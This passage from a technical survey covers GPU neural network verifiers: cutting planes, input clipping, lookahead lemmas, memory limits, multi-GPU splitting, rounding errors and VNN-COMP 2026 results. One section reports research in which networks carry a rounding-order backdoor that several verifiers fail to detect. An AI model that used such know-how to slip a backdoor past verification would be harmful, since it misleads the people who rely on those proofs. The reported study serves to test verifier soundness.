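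BICCOS shortens its cuts so that each one excludes more of the search space. A cut on 20 neurons excludes one of the 2^20 combinations of their states, and each neuron dropped from the cut doubles the share it excludes. To decide what to drop, BICCOS ranks the splits by how much each raised the lower bound. It keeps every split with a positive multiplier, drops some of the lowest-ranked of the rest, and bounds the subproblem again. If the new bound still verifies the subproblem, the shorter cut is valid, and BICCOS tries to shorten it further.

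BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different splits before the main search. A cut from one tree can tighten the bounds in another. After a short time limit, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

BICCOS needs no MIP solver, and the GPU computes the bounds for both steps. It proved 125 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 140 on TinyImageNet, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. MIP cuts did better on the smaller oval22 networks, where Zhou, Brix and colleagues verified 83.3% of the problems with them and 73.3% with BICCOS cuts alone. A version that could use both kinds of cuts verified 86.7%.

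NeuralSAT and similar verifiers, which borrow their search from solvers for logical formulas, can store the same information in a conflict clause, which in the example would be "not both active". Once a branch fixes one of the neurons as active, the clause forces the other to be inactive with almost no computation. But the clause has no effect in a subproblem where neither neuron is fixed, so it would leave the first bound on z at 3, while the cut lowers it to 2. These verifiers also treat each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, so they cannot fully use bound propagation to shorten their clauses as BICCOS does.

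### Shrinking the input region

Bound propagation produces linear functions of the input that verifiers normally use once and discard. Clip-and-Verify, from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, keeps them as constraints.

In the same example, the first bound is z ≤ x₁ + 2. It proves z ≤ 2 wherever x₁ ≤ 0, so the verifier can cut the box from −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. Bounding this half gives z ≤ (4x₁ + 4)/3, which proves z ≤ 2 up to x₁ = 0.5. Each of these passes removes half of the remaining box without splitting it. Ordinary input splitting would have bounded the discarded halves as separate subproblems.

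ReLU splits also give constraints on the network input x. If a branch fixes a neuron as active and the neuron's input is at most A·x + c, then every x in that subproblem satisfies A·x + c ≥ 0.

Clip-and-Verify uses these constraints in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box with a short formula for each input, then recomputes the neurons' limits from their stored linear bounds. This takes 0.3 seconds on a network where repeating the full propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Complete clipping also tightens the limits of selected neurons individually. With one constraint, the verifier finds the exact best value of the single multiplier by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

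Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested both versions of clipping on benchmarks that use input splitting. The table compares them with α,β-CROWN without clipping. The work per subproblem is the reduction in tree size divided by the speed-up, so it includes start-up time. In these tests, the relaxed version also clips each child separately after the split.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Tree smaller by | Work per subproblem | Speed-up |
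|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control) | Relaxed | 2.1 | × 1.8 | 1.2 |
| lsnc (control) | Complete | 27 | × 20 | 1.4 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 2.8 | × 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 4.7 | × 2.8 | 1.7 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | Relaxed | 1.9 | × 1.4 | 1.4 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | Complete | 2.1 | × 3.7 | 0.56 |

The 96% reduction in subproblems that the paper highlights is for the lsnc benchmark, where running time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the search tree but nearly doubled the running time.

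The gains were larger on much longer searches. One task was to prove within three days that a neural network keeps a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor stable. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish. It needed 2.6 billion subproblems and 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and 1.1 billion subproblems and 22 hours with complete clipping. Complete clipping did not slow the verifier here, since it bounded slightly more subproblems per second than with relaxed clipping. On a version with a larger region, only the run with complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

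Clipping also helps when the verifier splits ReLUs. Adding it to BICCOS raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. On a small vision transformer, clipping cut the number of subproblems by nearly 45% and the average time by half.

### Lemmas found before the search

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) look for useful facts before the first split. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU as active, then as inactive, and runs one fast bound pass per case. If a case proves impossible, the neuron must be in the other state throughout the region. If a case forces another neuron into one state, the method records an implication, such as "if neuron 3 is active, neuron 8 is inactive". Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the looser of the two bounds on any neuron is valid for the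 whole region, and it may be tighter than the original.

A logic solver on the CPU then checks every subproblem against the recorded facts. If a subproblem's splits contradict these facts, the verifier discards it without bounding it. The same facts also help shorten BICCOS cuts.

Davis and Wu added the method to α,β-CROWN, which they ran on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and to Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. In each cell, the first number is without the lemmas and the second is with them. Subproblem counts and times are averages over the properties that each version proved.

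| Verifier and benchmark | Proved | Subproblems | Time | Share of time on lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91, 92 | 2,447, 1,583 | 5.1 s, 4.3 s | 0.2% |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88, 90 | 4,434, 2,713 | 13.3 s, 10.1 s | 0.4% |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95, 97 | 9,096, 2,652 | 17.9 s, 16.1 s | 2.0% |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131, 135 | 1,684, 1,763 | 31.0 s, 30.0 s | 6.0% |
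| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99, 124 | 1,724, 795 | 142 s, 76 s | 2.6% |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102, 137 | 16, 13 | 12.8 s, 37.7 s | 19.2% |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242, 266 | 3,983, 2,309 | 42.5 s, 25.9 s | under 0.1% |

On the three CIFAR-10 networks (the CNN rows), the reduction is equivalent to 0.6, 0.7 and 1.8 levels of the search tree. The network with the largest original tree has the largest reduction, as would be expected if the lemmas removed a share of the splits, but three networks are too few to establish that.

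Davis and Wu report that the networks in the α,β-CROWN tests have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. That range can only apply to TinyImageNet, because the layer sizes that Zhang and colleagues list imply about 0.2 million parameters for the two CNN-A networks and 2.1 million for CNN-B. The average tree did not shrink on TinyImageNet, but the lemmas could still have helped on individual properties, since the four extra proofs may have been harder than the rest and raised the average tree size.

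### Learning while running in batches

A verifier that learns from one subproblem and applies the result to others can lose some of that benefit by running in batches.

GCP-CROWN's average tree on Base has 2,581 subproblems, and its batch size there is 1,024, so searching the tree would take about 11 rounds if it were balanced. A sequential search could use new information after each of about 1,300 splits, while the batched search can do so only about 10 times. About half of the subproblems in a balanced tree are also on its lowest level, where the GPU bounds them nearly all at once.

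GCP-CROWN finds cuts on the CPU while the GPU searches. When there are more subproblems than fit in a batch, it reverses the usual order and takes the easiest first, leaving the hard ones until it has better cuts. BICCOS processes the shallowest subproblems first, since their cuts involve the fewest neurons, and it builds preliminary trees to get cuts before the main search starts. It also uses one set of cuts for the whole batch. Neurons that a subproblem has already fixed get their own multipliers, so the program does not have to rewrite the cuts for each subproblem.

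Clip-and-Verify largely avoids the conflict because its constraints pass from parent to child and never between branches. Lookahead lemmas avoid it at the start, when all the probes are independent. Davis and Wu's method can also repeat the probes later, but only when no splits are in force, so that the new facts hold for the whole problem. A depth-first solver can backtrack to such a point, but a batched search rarely reaches one because it has hundreds of subproblems open at different depths.

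The main experiments on these methods do not vary the batch size for a given network, so the number of extra subproblems caused by delayed learning is unknown.

### Which gains need a GPU

A method that makes the tree 5 times smaller but doubles the work per subproblem saves the same share of time on any machine. The GPU matters when the extra work parallelizes better than the original work, or when a one-off computation would otherwise use up the time limit.

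Cuts from a MIP solver are useful even without a GPU. On Base, Gurobi with its own cuts left as many properties unproved as β-CROWN did on a GPU, and on Wide it left fewer. The GPU's contribution is clearest on Wide, where Gurobi and GCP-CROWN searched trees of almost the same size (2,030 and 2,095 subproblems) but GCP-CROWN was 68 times faster. That speedup also includes the effect of replacing linear programming with bound propagation. On the larger CNN-B-Adv network, cuts did not make up for Gurobi's slow bounding, and it verified 27% of the images, compared with 46.5% for β-CROWN.

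Relaxed clipping takes so little arithmetic that a CPU verifier should benefit about as much as a GPU verifier. Complete clipping takes more, because it solves a small problem for every selected neuron in every subproblem. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues estimate in a presentation that applying it to all the neurons of the small vision transformer would mean solving 152,000 linear programs per subproblem. Their routine is far faster than a general solver, but they do not report its speed on a CPU.

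Lookahead lemmas helped the CPU verifier Marabou prove 10 to 34% more properties, but the GPU verifier α,β-CROWN only 1 to 3% more, partly because α,β-CROWN had fewer unsolved properties left. Probing is much faster on a GPU. Marabou spent an average of 135 seconds on lookahead for MNIST networks with about 350 unstable neurons, while α,β-CROWN probed about 2,300 neurons of CNN-B-Adv in about 4 seconds.

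BICCOS probably depends on the GPU the most. It can learn only from subproblems that it has proved, and an LP-based verifier that bounds one subproblem per second would prove few within the time limit. Its preliminary trees also add less running time on a GPU, because the search starts with too few subproblems to fill a batch.

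## Limits set by GPU memory and rounding errors

A verifier stops with an error if its arrays do not fit in GPU memory, even if it has time left. GPU memory is small compared with a server's main memory. The machine on which Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly had 512 GB of main memory and 16 GB of GPU memory.

### What has to fit

The table gives the sizes of the main arrays during branch and bound on a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The sizes are for a batch of 4,096 subproblems, with 4 bytes per number and one output specification per subproblem. An output specification is a condition to prove, such as "the score for 7 exceeds the score for 3".

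| Array | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | layers × neurons × neurons | 1.5 MB |
| Coefficient matrix at one layer | subproblems × specifications × neurons | 4 MB |
| Neuron bounds l and u | 2 × subproblems × layers × neurons | 50 MB |
| α parameters | layers × specifications × subproblems × neurons | 25 MB |

All subproblems share the weights, but the other arrays grow in proportion to the batch.

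Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on a network of this size and measured a peak of 212 MB with a batch of 512 and 1,537 MB with a batch of 4,096. They attribute nearly all of the 1.5 GB to the α parameters, which would then take up about 1,000 times as much memory as the weights. But α parameters of the shape they give would take up only 25 MB with one specification per subproblem, or 226 MB with nine, one for each wrong digit. Tuning α probably uses the rest, because PyTorch keeps the intermediate results of a pass until it has computed the gradients, and the optimiser usually stores running averages for every slope. Each extra subproblem took about 0.37 MB, a quarter as much as the network's weights.

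The α parameters can also take up a lot of memory before any splitting. When the verifier tunes the bounds on a hidden layer, every neuron in that layer counts as a specification and has its own slopes for every earlier layer. The six-layer network has 15 such pairs of layers with 256 × 256 slopes each, which take about 4 MB. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-100, with 95 MB of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin report over 4 GB of α parameters, even though the verifier proved the property without branching.

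### How memory cuts off the scaling curve

Bounding n layers of N neurons takes on the order of n²N³ operations, and each coefficient matrix has N² entries. A GPU 1,000 times faster can therefore bound a network 10 times wider in the same time, but the wider network's matrices need 100 times as much memory.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the memory needed for plain CROWN bounds without branching. A network with four layers of width 4,096 needed 3.8 GB. Doubling the width raised this to 14.8 GB, and doubling the depth instead raised it to 16.7 GB. A four-layer network on a 16 GB GPU therefore cannot be much wider than 8,192. Bounding every layer of a network of that width takes roughly 13 trillion operations, or about two seconds at the V100's specified rate. Even at a tenth of that rate it would take about 20 seconds, so memory would limit the size of the network long before a time limit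 of several minutes did.

Running time rises smoothly with width until the GPU runs out of memory. Faster arithmetic does not raise the maximum width, and doubling the memory raises it by a factor of only √2, about 1.4.

A verifier can save memory by splitting the rows of a coefficient matrix into chunks. The rows are independent, so each chunk can have its own backward pass. GPUPoly does this when the matrix for a layer does not fit in memory. With 10 chunks, the matrix takes a tenth of the memory and the number of multiplications stays the same, but the GPU runs 10 chains of products one after another. This adds little time if each chunk is large enough to keep the GPU busy. With small chunks, much of the hardware is idle and the running time approaches 10 times the original. Chunking doesn't reduce the memory needed for the weights.

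*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for a related problem, in which the program must check every node of the search tree. Its method carries linear bounds forward from the input, so each neuron needs two formulas, each with one coefficient per input. For a network with 784 inputs, these formulas take about 784 times as much memory as two interval limits. The program runs fewer threads at once to fit within the GPU's memory.

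In branch and bound, batches serve the same purpose as chunks. At 0.37 MB per subproblem, a 24 GB GPU can hold about 65,000 subproblems of the six-layer network. A medium-sized CIFAR-100 residual network peaked at 960 MB with a batch of 64, or at most 15 MB per subproblem, so the same GPU can hold about 1,600. A larger network therefore has to run in smaller batches, in addition to taking longer per subproblem.

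### Splitting one network over two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to the library that α,β-CROWN is built on. They tested both on two Nvidia A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices across GPUs. With two GPUs, each holds half of a layer's neurons, multiplies its half of the matrices, and adds its partial result to the other's. The test network had 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output, and the batch size was 2,048. Its first weight matrix takes 4 GB, and one coefficient matrix for the whole batch takes 2 GB. Peak memory use on a single GPU was 26,826 MB, enough for the weights and about 11 arrays the size of that coefficient matrix. On two GPUs, it was 13,513 MB each. This is a reduction by a factor of 1.985 rather than 2 because both GPUs need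 a full copy of the input and some space for communication.

The method works less well on deeper networks. Bounding a hidden neuron exactly requires a backward pass through neurons on both GPUs, with an exchange of data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin avoided this by using intervals for the hidden neurons inside the split layers, which is why their bounds on the six-layer network were so loose. They estimate that the interval width grows as ρ^k, where k is the number of layers in a split group and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute weights. They suggest a more careful exchange of data could recover most of the lost tightness, but they did not implement one.

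Their other technique, called fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the weights. Each GPU collects the missing half of a layer's weight matrix just before computing that layer, then deletes the full matrix immediately afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, and the bounds were identical to the last bit in every test. However, both GPUs perform the whole calculation, so adding the second one reduces the memory needed on each but doesn't make the calculation faster.

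The table gives peak memory per GPU for three wide networks. The last column is the most that halving the weights could save.

| Layers × width | One GPU | Two GPUs | Saving | Half of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4,096 | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB | 1,273 MB (34%) | 130 MB |
| 4 × 8,192 | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB | 4,977 MB (34%) | 540 MB |
| 8 × 4,096 | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB | 6,494 MB (39%) | 270 MB |

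The savings are 9 to 24 times larger than splitting the weights can explain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the single-GPU program also holds extra buffers, which the split version partly avoids, so a single-GPU program that released those buffers might save nearly as much. Their formula, which leaves the buffers out, predicts a saving of only 12 to 21%. Under this formula, adding GPUs helps less and less because every GPU still needs full coefficient matrices and one full weight matrix. For a four-layer network with two coefficient matrices in memory, the predicted saving is 17% with two GPUs and 42% with eight, and it never exceeds 50%. They did not test more than two GPUs.

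At widths of 1,024 and below, splitting the weights across GPUs did not reduce peak memory. It did not help in branch and bound either, where the weights are a small part of the total. On the six-layer network with 4,096 subproblems, the peak rose from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB per GPU because of the communication buffers. On the medium residual network it fell from 960 to 930 MB, and on the large one it rose from 4,611 to 4,642 MB. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed 1,020 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to split the α parameters. These divide by subproblem, so giving each GPU its own subproblems would split them too.

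### An advantage that came from unequal workloads

In early branch-and-bound runs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw an apparent 27-fold advantage for the two-GPU version, which they traced to a difference in settings. The single-GPU version automatically enlarged its batch and removed finished subproblems in the middle of a round. The two-GPU version had both features switched off to keep the GPUs synchronized, so the two versions processed different sets of subproblems.

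Batch size alone can badly distort a memory comparison. On the six-layer network, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 multiplied peak memory use by 7.3 on the same GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that makes both versions use a fixed batch size and skip the mid-round removal. With this setting, both versions processed 6,236 subproblems in 10 rounds at a batch size of 512 and 49,888 at 4,096, and one version's advantage over the other disappeared.

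The same error can affect any comparison of verifiers that adjust their batches to the hardware. Reporting the number of subproblems alongside time and memory makes the error easy to detect.

### Spreading the search tree over several GPUs

Dividing the search tree is an older idea than splitting the network. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes a divide-and-conquer method for the CPU verifier Marabou. The method divides the input region or fixes ReLUs to create subproblems that different processors can work on.

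*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for attacks that may change up to a fixed number of pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. The verifier groups these sets into nodes, bounds each node, and splits the nodes it cannot prove. The main experiments shared the nodes among four GPUs. With five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the test cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. Deng and colleagues also tested a version without batching and without the extra GPUs, but they removed both at once, so the results don't show the speed-up per added GPU.

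Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention earlier work on sharing the tree among GPUs but leave their own attempt to future work, so they report no speed-up. In the best case, P GPUs bound P times as many subproblems per second as one. Four GPUs would then add two levels to a balanced tree within the same time limit, and eight would add three.

Small trees would gain less from additional GPUs, because some cannot keep even one GPU's batch full. Lopsided trees can leave one GPU idle unless the program moves subproblems between GPUs. Methods such as BICCOS must also share their cuts between GPUs, or each GPU will use only the cuts found in its own part of the tree.

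Verifying a different image on each of P GPUs is much simpler and should make a whole benchmark run almost P times faster. This approach does not shorten the time for any single problem, so it doesn't help with problems that are too hard for one GPU.

### Why a computed bound can be wrong

With a single pair of split layers, tensor parallelism gave bounds that differed from the single-GPU bounds by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The GPUs used the same formula but added the numbers in a different order. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

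*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

A GPU divides a sum among many threads, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking the results of neural network computations, also lists merged GPU routines and changes in scheduling as reasons that results differ between runs. Some systems remove these differences, but they run more slowly and take more engineering effort.

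Rounding causes two problems for a verifier. First, the computed bound can be wrong. If the true lower bound of a subproblem is −0.00000002 and the GPU computes 0.00000001, the verifier discards a subproblem that it has not proved. Second, the network itself runs in floating-point arithmetic, so it can behave differently from the real-valued function that the verifier analyses. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show this for SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

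### Outward rounding in GPUPoly

GPUPoly replaces every coefficient in its linear bounds with an interval that contains the exact value. With three decimal digits, for example, it would store 1/3 as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. It rounds the lower end of each result down and the upper end up, so rounding can only widen the interval. To allow for errors in the network's own arithmetic, it also moves each term of a sum to the next representable number in the safe direction.

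Müller and colleagues report that this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. Doubling the memory per coefficient makes the widest network that fits about 1.4 times narrower. GPUPoly's speed-ups over the CPU version already include this extra work.

Most other GPU verifiers do not allow for rounding errors. Müller and colleagues note that CROWN-IBP does not account for them, so some of its proofs could be wrong. α,β-CROWN uses PyTorch's ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Switching to 64 bits makes each operation's rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but it doubles memory use, as GPUPoly's intervals do, and does not guarantee valid bounds.

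### Networks that change with the hardware

Szász and colleagues built networks that deliberately exploit rounding. They added a neuron to an MNIST classifier, and the neuron's output depends on the order of addition in a sum. In the hardest version, the sum consists of 512 ones, followed by a very large number ω and then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the sum is 0. The neuron then activates a backdoor that changes the network's predictions.

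In one of the easier versions, accuracy depended heavily on the environment. On a GPU with PyTorch, the network classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it used batches of 10.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and MN-BaB detected only the easiest of the three order-based backdoors. No configuration detected the hardest one, or a fourth backdoor that activates when the network runs at a different precision from the verifier. The hardest order-based backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still detect it because some order of additions would activate it.

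These networks contain weights as large as 2⁵³, which training would not normally produce. The results show that an attacker could deceive a verifier, not that proofs about ordinary networks are often wrong. A proof about an ordinary network is most likely to be wrong when the proved margin is close to zero.

The findings also cast doubt on part of GPUPoly's guarantee. Müller and colleagues state that the guarantee covers every order of operations, but Szász and colleagues prove that the widening technique behind this claim, which an earlier CPU verifier also uses, can miss some results when the order is unknown. They did not test GPUPoly. If the order is fixed and known, interval propagation that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules is sound for the network as it runs. Finding the order that gives the lowest possible sum is harder, and they suspect it is NP-hard.

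Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic directly, on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

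### Checking violations in VNN-COMP 2026

Rounding also affects claims that a property is false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in how the annual competition checks such claims. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged false.

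Suppose the property is that y = 1.00005 − x is positive for all x ≤ 1. This is true, since the minimum of y is 0.00005. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 counts as valid and gives y = −0.00005. One tool could then prove the property while another reports a violation, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

In 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also violates the property exactly, the violation counts as correct. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not count the result as evidence against tools that claim to have proved the property. In the example, x = 1 gives y = 0.00005, so it falls in this category.

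Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since ONNX Runtime also rounds and a borderline input could get a different result on another system. The rule also covers only violations, so a tool that wrongly reports a property as proved because of rounding loses 150 points only if another tool finds an input that passes the exact check.

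## How large the verified networks have become, and why

Published proofs covered networks of 300 neurons in 2017 and nearly a million in 2021. Verifiers moved to GPUs during those years, but researchers also began training networks to be easier to verify. Several of the largest results come from incomplete verifiers or cover tiny input regions, so network size alone is not very informative.

### Landmark sizes

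Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

| Year | Verifier | Hardware | Network | Neurons | Parameters | Radius | Training | Verifier type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | CPU | ACAS Xu | 300 | 13,000 | Up to 0.1 | Ordinary | Complete |
| 2020 | BaBSR | CPU | CIFAR-10 Base and Wide | 3,172 and 6,244 | – | Varies | – | Complete |
| 2021 | β-CROWN | RTX 3090 GPU | CIFAR-10 Base and Wide | 3,172 and 6,244 | – | Varies | – | Complete |
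| 2021 | GPUPoly | V100 GPU | CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 558,000 | – | 1/500 | PGD | Incomplete |
| 2021 | GPUPoly | V100 GPU | CIFAR-10 ResNet34 | 967,000 | – | 8/255 | DiffAI | Incomplete |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN with lookahead lemmas | A100 GPU | TinyImageNet ResNet | – | 3.6 million, or at least 14.4 million | – | – | Complete |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | A10G GPU | VGG16 (VNN-COMP) | 13.6 million | 138 million | – | Ordinary | Complete |

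The first GPU results for complete verification used the same networks as earlier work, and the gain was fewer timeouts. β-CROWN and GPUPoly both date from 2021 and both ran on GPUs, but GPUPoly's ResNet34 is about 150 times the size of β-CROWN's Wide network.

VGG16, an image classifier for 224 × 224 colour pictures, has the most parameters and neurons of any network in the table. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in the 2026 competition, where the time limit averaged 20 minutes per property. Ladner and colleagues give only the number of parameters, so the neuron count here is the total number of ReLUs in the standard architecture. Their results do not show whether any of the 18 proofs needed a split, since a complete verifier can prove a property with its first bound.

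### Why parameter counts mislead

Parameters are the weights and biases learned during training, while neurons are the ReLUs that a verifier has to bound. The number of unstable neurons depends on the input region as well as the network.

In VGG16, the layers with the most parameters are not the ones with the most neurons. The first fully connected layer has 4,096 neurons and about 103 million weights, three-quarters of all the parameters. The first two convolutional layers have 6.4 million neurons, almost half of the total, but fewer than 39,000 parameters, because every position in the image shares the same small filters. Most of the bounding happens in layers with few parameters, so parameter count is a poor measure of how much bounding a network needs.

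A network can also have many parameters and still be easy to verify. The Two-Level Lattice benchmark networks in the 2026 competition have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Many of the weights are zero because the benchmark's designer stacked several separate computation paths into one fully connected network. Four verifiers on GPU machines correctly decided all 32 problems.

At the other extreme, Ladner and colleagues list a network with 275 parameters and six inputs for a benchmark on the stability of a simulated quadrotor. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new GPU verifier, proved any of the benchmark's 68 true properties, although the time limit averaged only about 27 seconds.

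Published parameter counts can conflict. Ladner and colleagues give 3.6 million for the TinyImageNet network, while Davis and Wu report 14.4 to 31.6 million. The higher range seems plausible for residual networks of this kind. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's large CIFAR-100 network, though a different one, had 95 MB of weights, or about 24 million parameters at 4 bytes each.

Unstable neurons are the best guide to difficulty, and papers rarely report them. Relusplitter, a benchmark generator, makes the point directly. It rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some stable neurons become unstable. One way to do this uses the identity

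z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

Suppose the input z of a stable neuron lies between 1 and 3. The neuron outputs z, so the verifier handles it exactly. Replacing z with the equal expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) introduces two unstable ReLUs. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows the first to be 0.5 and the second to be 0, so the upper bound on the output rises from 2 to 2.5. The network still computes the same function, but the property is harder to prove.

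### Training

Training has probably done as much as hardware to raise the network sizes in the incomplete rows. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on two MNIST networks with the same 176,000-neuron architecture, both trained with CROWN-IBP, which uses bounds on the network's worst-case behaviour. Judging by their names, one was trained with a radius of 0.2 and the other with 0.4. GPUPoly verified 72% of the correctly classified images on the first network at a test radius of 0.258, and 95% on the second even at the larger radius of 0.3.

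DiffAI training made a much larger radius provable on ResNet18 than PGD training did, but the resulting network was less accurate. GPUPoly verified a similar share of the correctly classified images on each version, 79% after PGD training and 72% after DiffAI. The DiffAI version classified only 372 of 1,000 images correctly, less than half as many as the PGD version.

Training also affects how much harder a larger network is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks of two widths with MTL-IBP, another method that includes worst-case bounds in the training objective. He then ran α,β-CROWN on them with a 1,000-second limit. Each figure covers all 10,000 test images.

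| Radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At a radius of 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts and lowered the proved share by 5.8 percentage points. The 7.8-point rise in timeouts could fully explain that drop. At 8/255, widening did not change the timeouts, probably because training for a large radius leaves so few unstable neurons that the extra width adds little difficulty. The larger radius also had fewer timeouts overall, so radius alone is a poor measure of difficulty when the training also differs.

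### Radius

If everything else stays fixed, a smaller perturbation radius makes a proof much easier. Reluplex's running times on one ACAS Xu network differed more than 2,000-fold between the smallest and largest radius. Bunel and colleagues later used this effect in their convolutional benchmarks, testing a range of radii on each network to vary the difficulty while keeping the network small enough for their linear-programming solver.

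The radius of 1/500 in the PGD-trained ResNet18 result is also small in practice. Digital images usually store each colour value in 256 steps, which are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1/500 is about half a step, so the region around a stored image contains no other stored image. At a radius of 1/255, the region around a CIFAR-10 picture contains 3^3072 possible stored images, as Müller and colleagues calculate. A proof at 1/500 still rules out errors from tiny real-valued changes, such as noise added after the image is decoded, but it does not cover the altered image files that an attacker could submit.

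MetaRoom, one of the 2026 benchmarks, has even smaller regions. Its properties let the camera move by distances such as 0.00001 metres or turn by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. Its networks recognise indoor objects and have up to 7.4 million parameters. Three verifiers decided 99 of the 100 problems, and a fourth decided 98.

### Easier properties

A property can also be easy because it lets only a few inputs change. The VGG16 properties range from changing a single input value to changing all 150,528. If one value changes, at most 576 of the first layer's 3.2 million neurons can vary, because the layer has 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels. The other neurons are constants, so the verification problem is much smaller even though the network still has 138 million parameters. The competition results do not separate properties by how many inputs change, and the benchmark description gives no radius,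 so it is impossible to tell from the 18 proofs how much of VGG16's size α,β-CROWN had to deal with.

The choice of properties matters just as much. On the six networks that Kaulen trained (the four above and two for TinyImageNet), α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 properties. He then chose 60 of those properties for the competition, favouring slow ones, and α,β-CROWN failed to decide 22 (37%) of them. The competition's time limit was shorter, averaging about 6 minutes, but the choice of properties accounts for most of the difference, since 18 of the 60 had already timed out at 1,000 seconds.

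"Solved" can also mean that the verifier found a violation, which is often much easier than a proof, so a large network in a solved problem should not automatically be counted as verified. All six problems in a Collins Aerospace benchmark, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, ended in violations. On a traffic-sign benchmark with up to 1.7 million parameters, α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 problems, and no verifier proved any property.

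### Incomplete proofs beside complete ones

A sound incomplete verifier's proofs are as valid as any others, but it can leave some properties undecided. GPUPoly left 127 correctly classified images undecided on ResNet34, and a faster GPU would not change that, because the program has no way to continue after failing to prove a property.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, uses the same bounding library and tuned slopes as α,β-CROWN but never splits. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. SuperSimple ran on a CPU and α,β-CROWN on a GPU, but the hardware is unlikely to explain that gap because there were only 300 neurons to bound. On MalBeWare, a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting added almost nothing. A record on a benchmark like MalBeWare therefore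 would not show whether the verifier used splitting.

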